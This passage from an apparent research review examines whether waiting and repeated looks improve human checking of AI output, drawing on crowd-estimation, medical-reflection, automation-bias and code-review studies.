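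A player's two guesses also became less alike as the delay grew. The correlation between them fell from above 0.8 for simultaneous guesses to about 0.5 after several weeks, and the share of players whose guesses fell on opposite sides of the true number rose from about 15% to more than 25%. The pattern was the same in all three years, and van Dolder and van den Assem conclude that the benefit of delay is more reliable than the failed replication suggested.

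Nobody assigned the delays at random, however, so the researchers advise some caution. Someone who enters again after five weeks may be a regular visitor who has walked past the container many times, or may have talked to other players in the meantime. The casino data show signs of such learning. Second guesses were more accurate than first guesses in all three years, whereas in the laboratory they were less accurate. In 2013, the squared error fell from 3.12 for first guesses to 2.73 for second guesses, and to 2.47 for the average of the two. A reviewer who waits in ordinary working life also has chances to learn, so the casino data may fairly reflect what waiting does for her, but they are a poor measure of the effect of time alone.

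Averaging five guesses submitted within about half a day of each other was roughly as good as, or better than, averaging two guesses more than six days apart. If the same holds for reviewing AI output, a team with a deadline would do better to check it several times today than once more next week.

### Noise and bias

Second guesses help less than one might hope, even after weeks, because much of a person's error stays the same each time. Van Dolder and van den Assem describe this with a model that splits the error of any one guess into three parts:

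error = m + u + v.

Here m is the common bias. For example, the shape of the glass might make it look fuller to everyone than it is. Personal bias, u, differs between people but stays the same each time a person looks, and its variance across people is t. Noise, v, changes with every look and has variance s. Both u and v average to zero over many people.

Suppose one person looks n times and averages her guesses. The common bias and her personal bias are the same in every guess, so averaging leaves them untouched. Only the noise shrinks, and its variance falls to s/n. Her expected squared error is

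m² + t + s/n.

If N different people look once each, their personal biases differ too and partly cancel. The expected squared error of their average is

m² + (t + s)/N.

As one person's looks go on without end, s/n falls to zero and her error settles at m² + t. To find how many people would do equally well with one look each, set (t + s)/N equal to t. This gives

N = 1 + s/t.

If personal bias has twice the variance of noise (t = 2 and s = 1), averaging unlimited judgments from one person is as accurate as averaging one judgment each from 1.5 people. The next table gives the expected squared error in this case, leaving out the common bias.

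| Guesses averaged | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One guess | 3.0 |
| Two by the same person | 2.5 |
| Ten by the same person | 2.1 |
| Endless guesses by the same person | 2.0 |
| One each by two people | 1.5 |

These numbers are close to the results for the casino players. The researchers averaged each player's guesses in random order, so that learning would not inflate the result. They found that averaging infinitely many guesses from one person would be about as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.46 to 1.57 people. This implies that the variance of personal bias is about twice that of the noise.

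So far the model has treated the noise in each look as independent. But a person who guesses twice in a minute still counts the same way and remembers her first answer, so part of the noise repeats. If c is the correlation between the noise in her two guesses, the squared error of their average is m² + t + s(1 + c)/2. Waiting helps by reducing c. In the casino data, the part of the resemblance between a person's guesses that depended on delay halved about every eight days.

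With t = 2 and s = 1 again, suppose that c starts at 0.8. Two immediate guesses by one person then give an error of 2.9, against 3.0 for a single guess. Waiting eight days between guesses lowers the error to 2.7, and waiting sixteen days lowers it to 2.6. No wait can lower it below 2.5, but a second person's guess lowers it to 1.5 without any wait. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that, with unlimited time between guesses, combining endless guesses by one player would be as accurate as combining single guesses from 1.75 to 1.99 people.

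Repeating a judgment or adding more judges doesn't remove a bias that the judgments share. In 2015, the average of more than 400,000 casino guesses (the geometric mean, which suits guesses that vary by multiples) was 86% too high. If an AI output contains a false belief that is common in a field, a second reviewer from that field will probably share it, and the first reviewer may still hold it a month later.

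### From wrong guesses to missed errors

A reviewer either finds an error or misses it, and a later miss doesn't undo a find, so repeated looks aren't averaged. The distinction between bias and noise still applies. A reviewer's personal bias shows up as blind spots, the kinds of error she tends to miss every time, while noise shows up as lapses of attention that might not happen again.

In an example with invented numbers, a reviewer has an 80% chance per look of finding each error of a kind she usually sees, and a 10% chance per look of finding each error in her blind spots. If a document has equal numbers of both, her first look will catch 45% of the errors on average.

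She then looks again, with the same chances as before and no influence from the first look. She misses an easy error both times with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so she has now found 96% of those. She misses a blind-spot error both times with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so she has found 19% of those. In total she has found 57.5% of the errors, 12.5 percentage points more than after the first look.

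Now suppose that a colleague takes the second look instead. He also finds 45% of the errors, but his blind spots are unrelated to hers. He therefore finds 45% of the 55% that she missed, which adds 24.75 percentage points and brings the total to 69.75%. This is nearly twice what her own second look adds, because most of the errors left after her first look are ones she tends to miss. She would need five looks in total to find more errors than the two of them find with one look each.

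Her results never completely stop improving, unlike the casino player's, because she has some chance of noticing even a blind-spot error. If that chance were zero, she would never find more than half the errors, however often she looked.

This calculation leaves out the main effect a long gap might have. A reviewer who has forgotten her first wrong assumption may find that some of her blind spots have become easy errors. If the gap did this for a fifth of them, raising her chance of catching each one from 0.1 to 0.8, her second look would add 18.8 points instead of 12.5. The gap would have to do this for about 39% of her blind spots for her second look to match the colleague's single look. The case for extended deliberation depends most on this share, which none of the experiments on repeated judgement measures.

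The toy case also overstates how much the colleague's look adds, because people with the same training share blind spots. AI models that learned from similar data may share them too. If he missed exactly the kinds of error that she misses, his look would add 12.5 points, the same as hers.

### Doctors who reconsider a diagnosis

Medical experiments resemble sign-off more closely, because doctors commit to an answer and then reconsider it. The best-known method is deliberate reflection. The doctor reads a case, gives a first diagnosis, and lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are absent. Then she thinks of alternative diagnoses and does the same for each. According to *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, two recent reviews placed this method among the most consistently successful ways of improving diagnosis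 by changing how doctors think.

Nearly all of this reflection happens immediately after the first judgment. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues gave eight difficult written cases to 167 doctors who had just sat the Swiss specialist examination in internal medicine. For each case, the doctors wrote a diagnosis as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy, then immediately saw the case again and gave a final diagnosis. Some received no further instructions, while others listed the evidence for their first diagnosis, the evidence against it, or both before giving the final one.

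On a scale from 0 to 1, with half marks for partly correct answers, the average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26 on the second look. The kind of evidence that doctors looked for made no reliable difference. Doctors given no instructions also improved slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23. The second look immediately followed the first, so time away from the case cannot explain the improvement. But most of the mistakes remained, and the second look added an average of 108 seconds to a first look of 145 seconds, a substantial increase in active time for a gain of 0.04.

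Longer reflection seems to help more. Mamede and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which doctors also had to consider alternative diagnoses. This reflection took five to seven minutes a case and improved accuracy by 40% or more relative to the starting score. In other experiments, doctors who had recently seen a similar-looking disease wrongly diagnosed it again, and reflection counteracted the mistake. This bears on the argument for waiting because it suggests that a few minutes of structured work can overcome a misleading first idea that might otherwise take days to fade.

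These results don't settle whether the benefit comes from looking again or just from looking longer. All the doctors in the Swiss experiment returned to the case, and no group spent the extra two minutes on the first look. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* raises the same doubt about an earlier success with hospital residents, who may have gained from less biased thinking or simply from more time. Some evidence supports a separate second look. In other experiments, doctors told at the outset to be slow and careful did no better than doctors told to be quick. Mamede and colleagues suggest that going back to an answer prompts people to search for mistakes in it, which a general request for care does not.

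In an experiment at hospitals in Hamilton, Ontario, 47 residents diagnosed 16 cases, which took them 26 minutes on average, and then went through all 16 again, so they returned to each case after a short gap filled with other cases. They had instructions to reconsider every diagnosis carefully, but decided for themselves how hard to look. They spent 97 seconds on each case the first time and 17 seconds the second time, and changed 60 of 745 diagnoses.

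The number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 309 to 322. The diagnoses the residents changed had been much less accurate than the ones they kept, so they had some sense of where they had gone wrong. Yet they left 130 of the 158 completely wrong diagnoses unchanged, and they changed six fully correct ones, mostly for the worse. The researchers thought that most of the remaining errors came from missing knowledge, which a reviewer could get from a reference book or a colleague but not from reconsidering.

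On the same scale, the gain in Hamilton, from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2, was about a quarter of the Swiss gain. The Hamilton doctors had a gap but spent little active time, much less than the Swiss doctors, who had no gap. The comparison is rough because the Swiss cases were harder and left more room for improvement, but it gives no reason to think that a short gap can replace active time spent on a case.

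Reflection does not help everyone. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* reports an experiment in which students had to generate many alternative diagnoses, a few or none. Generating alternatives did not improve their accuracy. Students may know too little to recognise the right diagnosis when they think of it. The experiment also tested for "backfiring", in which reflection leads someone to abandon a correct first diagnosis. Any reviewer who rechecks correct work runs the same risk.

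Other medical experiments tested a delay without a second look at the case. Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, pooled the experiments in which doctors or students read a case, spent a few minutes on an unrelated task and then gave a diagnosis or prognosis. Comparison groups answered immediately or thought the case over. Distraction gave no reliable advantage (d = 0.14, 95% CI −0.16 to 0.43). Novices did better after distraction and experienced doctors did slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

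Thinking the case over did not reliably help either. In one of the pooled experiments, family doctors who could deliberate for as long as they wished took a median of 7 seconds. Vadillo and colleagues explain this by saying that people do most of their deciding while they read, which is also how Nieuwenstein and colleagues explained the choices between cars and apartments. If so, a break after reading can make little difference unless the person reads the material again.

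An experiment with a simulated heart patient supports this. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis* (2013), a summary on the US government's patient-safety site, residents examined the simulator and then received a checklist of the main parts of a heart examination. The checklist improved their diagnoses, but only if they could examine the simulator again afterwards. In Hamilton, half the residents could reread the full case, while the others saw only the main complaint and a photograph. Those who could reread the case made more revisions but were no more accurate, though at 17 seconds a case, few of them can have reread much.

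## Experiments on people checking AI output

The doctors in those experiments reconsidered their own diagnoses, whereas a person who reviews AI output judges a machine's answer and usually reads it before forming her own. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. If a reviewer misses errors because she defers to the AI, waiting will help only if it weakens her deference or she learns something in the meantime. Experiments with deliberately planted errors give some idea of how strong that deference is and what reduces it.

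### Which errors people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it, such as a company's emissions of a certain type in 2020. The workers had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables.

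The figures for the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong, so the researchers could see whether an early impression of the AI system would last. They scored only the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Some workers also had to correct any figure they rejected, and some could win a bonus for accuracy.

Workers caught 82% of spelling and digit errors and about 77% of figures that belonged to a different year or type of emissions. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules on what to count, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Similarly, the students in the proofreading experiments overlooked wrong words more often than misspellings.

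The workers caught 31% of the errors, fewer than the 50% they would have caught by tossing a coin. The figure must have looked right to most of them. Poor understanding of the rules also led workers to reject correct figures. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that depended on a distinction between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. These rates come from about one table for each kind of error, so other examples would give somewhat different numbers.

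Workers may have missed the error because their attention lapsed or because they did not understand the rule. If every worker had a 31% chance of noticing the error at each look, a second look would raise the detection rate (the share of errors found) to 52%. If 31% of workers understood the rule and the rest did not, a second look would add nothing unless some of the rest learned the rule in between. Each worker judged each table once, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

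The timing data weakly support the idea of blind spots. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, and they spent 55 seconds whether their own verdict was right or wrong. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI and other differences, slower workers were more accurate. They caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, so some of the extra time may only have made them more suspicious.

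Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures made a meaningful difference. Workers who had to type in the right value when they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, so overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the extra work and 66% without). A company that wants its reviewers to catch more errors should still avoid making rejection more work than approval. A worker's attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance. Sceptics missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

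In another experiment, general distrust of AI did not protect teachers from its mistakes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score and asked them for a final grade. According to Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece each graded work in their own subject, using a checklist of which parts of the answer were right. The suggested score was always five out of ten, but some students deserved an eight and others a two. The experiment also varied whether teachers believed the score came from an AI system or from a colleague.

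When the score was too harsh, teachers' final grades were 22% further from the correct grade if they thought the score came from an AI system rather than a colleague. When the score was too generous, who they thought had given it made no reliable difference.

Yet the teachers rated the AI system as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most said they did not want to use one. Goulas and colleagues think a harsh score made the system seem rigorous. Younger, better-educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred to the system most.

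Anyone who worked through the checklist could find the right grade, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain these errors. The suggested score seems to have biased teachers towards it. A delay might remove this bias, because a teacher who returned a week later, with the suggested score out of sight, might have forgotten it. The experiment didn't test this, because the teachers graded the work only once.

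### Following a wrong chatbot

People can also choose whether to ask an AI model for help and, if they do, must decide whether to believe it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

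Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, with a short, confident explanation either way. In the first experiment, 121 people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The 238 people with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

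People with the chatbot opened it on just over half the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. But they had chosen to ask, and many may have had no idea of the answer. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, because access to the chatbot was assigned at random. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

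Shaw and Nave then ran two more experiments. One compared a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle with no limit. In the other, some people earned money for each correct answer and were told after every puzzle whether they had got it right. In both experiments, each person also solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

| Condition | Puzzles solved without the chatbot | Wrong answers followed after consulting it |
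|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no time limit | 45.8% | 79.8% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 46.9% | 74.6% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 57.7% |

People with unlimited time followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with 30 seconds, but rushing may still do some harm. When Shaw and Nave pooled the experiments and scored the answers slightly differently, people adopted the wrong answer on 73% of the puzzles where they received one overall, and on about 80% under the time limit. They rejected the wrong answer and then found the right one 19.7% of the time overall, but only 6.2% of the time when they had 30 seconds.

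So extra time seems to help mainly those who already doubt the answer, because they can use it to work out a better one. This weakens the idea that a reviewer only needs more time. A reviewer with a whole week but no doubts is in much the same position as the people with no time limit, most of whom followed the chatbot.

Payment and feedback together more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, from 20.0% to 42.3%. Shaw and Nave did not test them separately. A bonus alone had no effect in Beck's experiment, so feedback may have caused most of the increase, though the tasks and payments were different. People who received feedback would have learned within a few puzzles that the chatbot made mistakes. Reviewers seldom know, when they sign off on an output, whether their last approval was right.

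### Slowing the reviewer down

One remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the AI model's. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before making an independent judgement, especially if it came with an explanation. Laypeople did the same. But forming a view first is practical only for short tasks, such as estimating a dose or guessing a diagnosis. A reviewer can hardly write her own version of a 40-page report before checking the AI's.

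Another remedy is a forced pause. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people answered 30 school science questions, each with two options. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw the AI assistant's answer and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The assistant was simulated and gave the right answer 71% of the time.

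Before the pause experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason had found in a similar task that doctors who first disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% of the time when it was lower. In the pause experiment, whenever participants in the pause condition had a trust level above 8, they saw a prompt to consider the advice carefully and had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer. They switched to wrong answers less often and made better final decisions than participants without the pause. Srinivasan and Thomason show the size of the improvement only in a chart, and each condition had just 30 people.

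People whose trust was low got a different ten-second delay, during which a message said the AI was thinking before its answer appeared. This did not improve their decisions. The two delays were meant to correct opposite problems, so they can't be compared cleanly. Still, the delay that helped was the one that let people examine the answer. It increased their active time, so it is only weak evidence that time spent away helps.

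We can also learn only a limited amount about sign-off from the pause, because the researchers measured over-reliance only on questions where the person had first disagreed with the assistant. Each question had two options, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong answer already had the right one, and the pause helped them keep it. People whose first answer matched the assistant's almost always stuck to it. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong on first reading has likewise agreed with the AI, and ten more seconds would give her no reason to change her mind.

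Srinivasan and Thomason also had the assistant add one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was high. This cut over-reliance by 10 to 23%, depending on the task, and it worked for both doctors and laypeople. In a later test with a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, they showed people a supporting explanation when trust was low and an argument for the other answer when it was high. People with high trust then switched to wrong answers 42.4% of the time, compared with 56.4% without the explanations. If a reviewer's main problem is that she never considers how the output could be wrong, a list of objections that an AI model can write in seconds may help her as much as a night's sleep.

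Much longer checking can backfire. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first estimated the probability that each choice was correct. They then read a long answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, researched the question online and gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its claims.

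The list brought no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This happened even though they had committed to an estimate beforehand and had access to the whole internet. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and most of them lacked the expertise in surgery or Lojban to judge what they found.

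This is the most direct evidence here against relying on longer deliberation. A reviewer who keeps thinking about an output she has approved may spend the time collecting reasons why it is correct, as the students choosing cars and apartments may have done. This problem has probably become worse since GPT-4, because newer models make fewer mistakes and explain them more fluently.

An earlier, preliminary experiment by the same team pointed in a similar direction. In it, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, an even older model. The model alone got 75% right, while people who talked with it got 69%, so they must have rejected more right answers than wrong ones. A second group, who also saw the model's arguments for both options, got 73%, not reliably different from the model alone.

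Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people questioned a language model before answering factual questions. On average, people sent 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. This gives no sign that long questioning exposed the model's errors. It also doesn't prove that asking more made people less accurate, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations.

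None of these experiments isolates the effect of a gap between two looks at the same answer. Recchia's participants worked over several weeks, but the study did not compare people who checked an answer in one sitting with people who returned to it days later. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors. These studies varied features such as warnings, sources, explanations, highlighting and expressions of uncertainty, but none varied the hours or days between two looks while holding active time fixed.

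Their review also suggests ways to help a reviewer without waiting. General warnings that an AI system can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects. In one study, such a warning made no difference to whether medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Citing sources tends to help because it makes checking easier, while explanations on their own can lead people to accept both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail improved error detection in three different tasks. Telling the emissions workers that the AI system often misapplies the rules on what to count would direct their attention to the errors they missed most often.

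### Feedback once the consequences are known

People catch some errors late mainly because new information arrives, not because they thought for longer. Suppose a manager approves a supplier contract that an AI model drafted. Three days later, the first invoice includes a fee she didn't expect, and she finds the clause that allows it. She would have found it sooner if the invoice had come on the day she approved the contract.

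An experimenter would need four groups to measure the effect of waiting itself. In this example with invented numbers, every group spends the same number of minutes looking at the contract again.

| Second look | Without the invoice | With the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 20% find the clause | 60% find the clause |
| Three days later | 25% find the clause | 65% find the clause |

Here the invoice adds 40 percentage points and the gap adds 5. Someone who compared only an immediate second look with a real-life catch three days later would see a 45-point difference and might credit all of it to extended deliberation.

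The same distinction between having more information and thinking for longer arises when AI models are trained on human ratings. People usually rate an answer as soon as they read it, so a model can learn to give answers that sound good but turn out badly. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which simulates what would happen if the user acted on the answer and takes those consequences into account in the rating. If the rating changes, it is because the rater has new information. She doesn't have to think about the answer for longer or wait for real consequences.

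Reviewers could use the same idea. Before approving the contract, the manager could ask an AI model to simulate the first year by drafting invoices under the contract's terms. If the simulation applied the clause correctly, it would reveal the fee. It would not reveal anything it left out, such as a change in the supplier's behaviour, and she would still have to wait to see that.

People don't always correct a mistaken belief, even after seeing results that contradict it. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which doctors gave a treatment to fictitious patients whom an AI system had classified as either highly or barely sensitive to it. All the patients were actually equally sensitive, and the doctors could have learned this from seeing who recovered, but they kept believing the classification. In the second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment. The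 doctors still made the same mistake, and they were no better at spotting it than laypeople had been in an earlier study.

Feedback worked much better for Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers than for the doctors. The puzzle solvers learned immediately that a particular answer was wrong, while the doctors had to compare recovery rates across many treated and untreated patients, and some patients recovered in every group. People probably notice an error most reliably when they can trace its consequences directly to it, as with the invoice. A flawed hiring model or a slightly wrong dosing rule might produce months of outcomes that don't look suspicious individually.

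### Human gates in a research pipeline

In most of these experiments, a person judged one short answer at a time, but Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, studied human review of whole research projects. They had a team of AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose a question, analyse a dataset and write up the results. In the baseline system, the agents did everything, including writing the code, and automatically moved from one stage to the next.

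The other system differed in two ways. Fixed, reproducible code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the choice of question, the method for separating cause from correlation (the identification strategy), and publication. People made the first two decisions before they could see any results, so an exciting finding could not sway them. Three experts then judged each run.

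Of 100 baseline runs, 72 had at least one critical failure, compared with 16 of 100 runs in the system with gates and fixed code. The experts also judged that more of that system's runs had a feasible question (83%, versus 37% at baseline), reported results that matched the analysis (78% versus 29%), and a credible identification strategy (65% versus 31%).

In the system with gates, 35% of runs failed the identification test, 22% failed the consistency test and 17% failed the feasibility test, yet only 16% were counted as having any failure. A likely explanation is that a gatekeeper could refuse to approve a defective run, and that such a refusal did not count as a failure. If so, the 16% measures how often bad work got through, and the other 84% includes defective runs that a gatekeeper stopped. Part of the improvement would then come simply from giving someone the power to stop a run, which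 nobody had in the baseline system.

Zhu and colleagues expected human gates to help most with data unlike anything the model had seen in training. As a rough measure of each dataset's familiarity, they counted its search results in PubMed, a database of medical papers.

| Dataset | PubMed results | Failures in baseline | Failures with gates and fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% |
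| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% |
| Qing-dynasty population registers | 2 | 88% | 16% |

The Qing-dynasty registers fit the prediction, with a drop of 72 percentage points, but the other three datasets do not. Of those three, the retirement study is the least familiar by this measure, yet it had the smallest drop (44 points). The pattern therefore depends on a single dataset, which differs from the rest in many other ways. The result is still consistent with the idea that people contribute most where the material is unfamiliar to the model.

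The main comparison can't show how much the humans contributed, because the gates and the fixed code were introduced together. Fixed code should prevent errors such as a faulty merge of two data files, or a reported coefficient that differs from the one in the analysis. A person at a gate is better placed to notice that the data cannot answer the question. In a further 80 runs meant to separate the two changes, Zhu and colleagues found signs that each helped independently, and more tentative signs that they reinforced each other. This is evidence that people contributed to the fall from 72% to 16%, but not that they caused all of it. The baseline also doesn't show whether a fresh session of an AI model at the same three gates would have stopped the same runs.

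The identification strategy was the weakest point, even though one gate existed specifically to review it. As with the emissions tables, the most common remaining errors were conceptual. The gatekeepers may have rightly refused some of these runs, so the result isn't their detection rate.

Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long the gatekeepers spent or how they paid attention. They do offer a mathematical model of how a researcher should divide her effort. Let λ be the share of her effort that she spends at the gate for one stage of the work, with the rest going to general oversight of the project. Let g and w be how productive her effort is in each of those uses. The agent at that stage produces n candidate outputs, and k is a number that sets how much of a burden each candidate creates. The logarithm of the quality of the work is then

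log Q = constant + w(1 − λ) − k n e^(−gλ).

The second term is the benefit of general oversight. The last is the burden of sorting through the candidates, which shrinks as she spends more effort at the gate. Quality is highest where moving a little effort from one use to the other makes no difference, which gives

λ = (1/g) × ln(k n g / w).

With k = 1, g = 3 and w = 2, she should spend about 14% of her effort at the gate if there is one candidate and about 67% if there are five. If k n g is no larger than w, the formula gives zero or less, and she should not have a gate at that stage. The experiment did not test this formula. The formula counts only the amount of effort, so an hour at the gate is worth the same whether she spends it in one sitting or spreads it over a week. A case for extended deliberation would need another term for the time between looks, and the experiment provides no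 data for estimating it.

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports another large experiment, on how much AI help improves people's own checking of research. In it, 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce published social science findings and detect errors in them. Teams were randomly assigned to work without AI, use ChatGPT as an assistant or leave most of the work to it. Those that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than those that left most of the work to it, but no better than those without AI. AI models have improved a great deal since teams like these began using ChatGPT, so the ranking might well be different with the models of late 2026.

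## Records of human review in software teams

Zhu's team did not record how long its gatekeepers spent at each gate. Software teams routinely keep records that come closer to showing how long reviewers spend. A programmer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, a page that shows which lines she proposes to add and remove. Colleagues read the change, comment on particular lines, and either ask for corrections or approve it. Someone then merges the request, which makes the change part of the program. Many teams forbid merging until someone other than the author has approved.

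GitHub, the largest site for code review, records who took each step and when. It also records what happened afterwards, including bug fixes and reverts (requests that undo an earlier change). AI systems now write a large share of pull requests, so software has the best records of people signing off on AI output. These records show when a reviewer approved a change and what she wrote, but not how long she spent reading it.

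### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each merged per month. The average active developer opened 21 requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, by which time about 90% of requests were labelled as AI-written.

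The number of requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but silently approved twice as many as before. The share of requests with commented reviews fell from 39% to 21%, but the total number of requests grew so much that the company's reviewers did roughly 1.7 times as many commented reviews as they had earlier, spread over far more code. A silent approval may follow a close reading that found nothing wrong.

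Quality did not visibly suffer, and the share of requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written code more often than other code. For each request merged after the announcement, they looked for a bug fix by the same author in the same repository (a project's store of code) within seven days. Authors opened such a fix 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written requests than after others.

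However, busy authors open more requests of every kind. He and colleagues therefore used new features as a placebo outcome, because defects in earlier code should not lead people to add features. Authors opened a new-feature request 4.8 points more often after AI-written requests. They estimated the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points (p = 0.78), slightly less than simple subtraction gives, and at 0.6 points over 14 days (p = 0.63). Chance could easily produce differences of this size.

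### Why quality appeared unchanged

One explanation is that human deliberation had never caught many serious defects, so the company lost little by reducing it. Older evidence makes this plausible. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) classified the issues that professional developers raised at review meetings. Only 18% were true defects, while 60% concerned readability or coding style and 22% needed no change.

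Another possible explanation is that AI review caught the errors that human reviewers used to catch. Automated review spread through the company as human review declined, so this explanation cannot be separated from the first using the records. Reviewers may also have saved their comments for the riskiest requests, in which case the company mainly lost the least important reviews.

The measures may also be too coarse to show the damage. The follow-up check compares AI-written requests with other requests from the same author and month, when both received the same reduced review. It therefore tests whether AI-written code needs more repair than other code, not what the missing reviews would have caught. Only the revert rate compares the company before and after the change, and people revert only the errors they notice and consider worth undoing.

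The check is also imprecise. Authors opened a bug fix within a week of about 45% of requests, and most of those fixes were probably unrelated to the request. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about 2 fewer to 2.5 more fixes per hundred AI-written requests. At the company's average of 7,000 requests a month, two extra fixes per hundred would be 140 a month. The check also leaves out fixes by colleagues and anything found after two weeks, although errors that surface late matter most here.

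However, He et al. estimate that at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, while all requests had grown 1.8 times. They could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

The study is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, which is all He and colleagues claim. But its measures could easily miss a moderate number of serious defects, so it only weakly supports the view that human deliberation adds nothing.

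Better data could show which explanation is right. The company could trace each later bug to the request that introduced it, record how serious it was, and continue for a year or more. It could also randomly assign low-risk requests to human review, AI review or neither. If human review catches little, requests with no review should turn out about as well as those with human review alone. If AI review has replaced human review, requests with either kind should turn out about equally well, and those with no review should do worse.

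Testing whether a gap before the second review helps would be harder. Suppose one request in 200 contains a serious error that the usual checks missed, and reviewers find 50% of these errors if they look again at once and 60% if they look again three days later. A study would need about 390 such errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Reviewers would have to look at about 156,000 requests in all, which is most of what the company produced in 28 months. The experiment could be far smaller if researchers planted errors in the requests.

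### Public repositories

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular public repositories and found no recorded review for 61.4%. AI systems alone reviewed another 23%, so people took part in reviewing about 16%.

These figures mostly reflect which repositories AI agents work in. In repositories that also had human-written requests in the sample, 28.9% of AI-written requests and 34.5% of human-written ones had no review. People took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

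About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written requests. Some of the remaining comments are not serious criticism, since Duma and colleagues count "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review. Conversely, a maintainer (one of the people who decide what goes into a project) can read a request closely and merge it without leaving a review.

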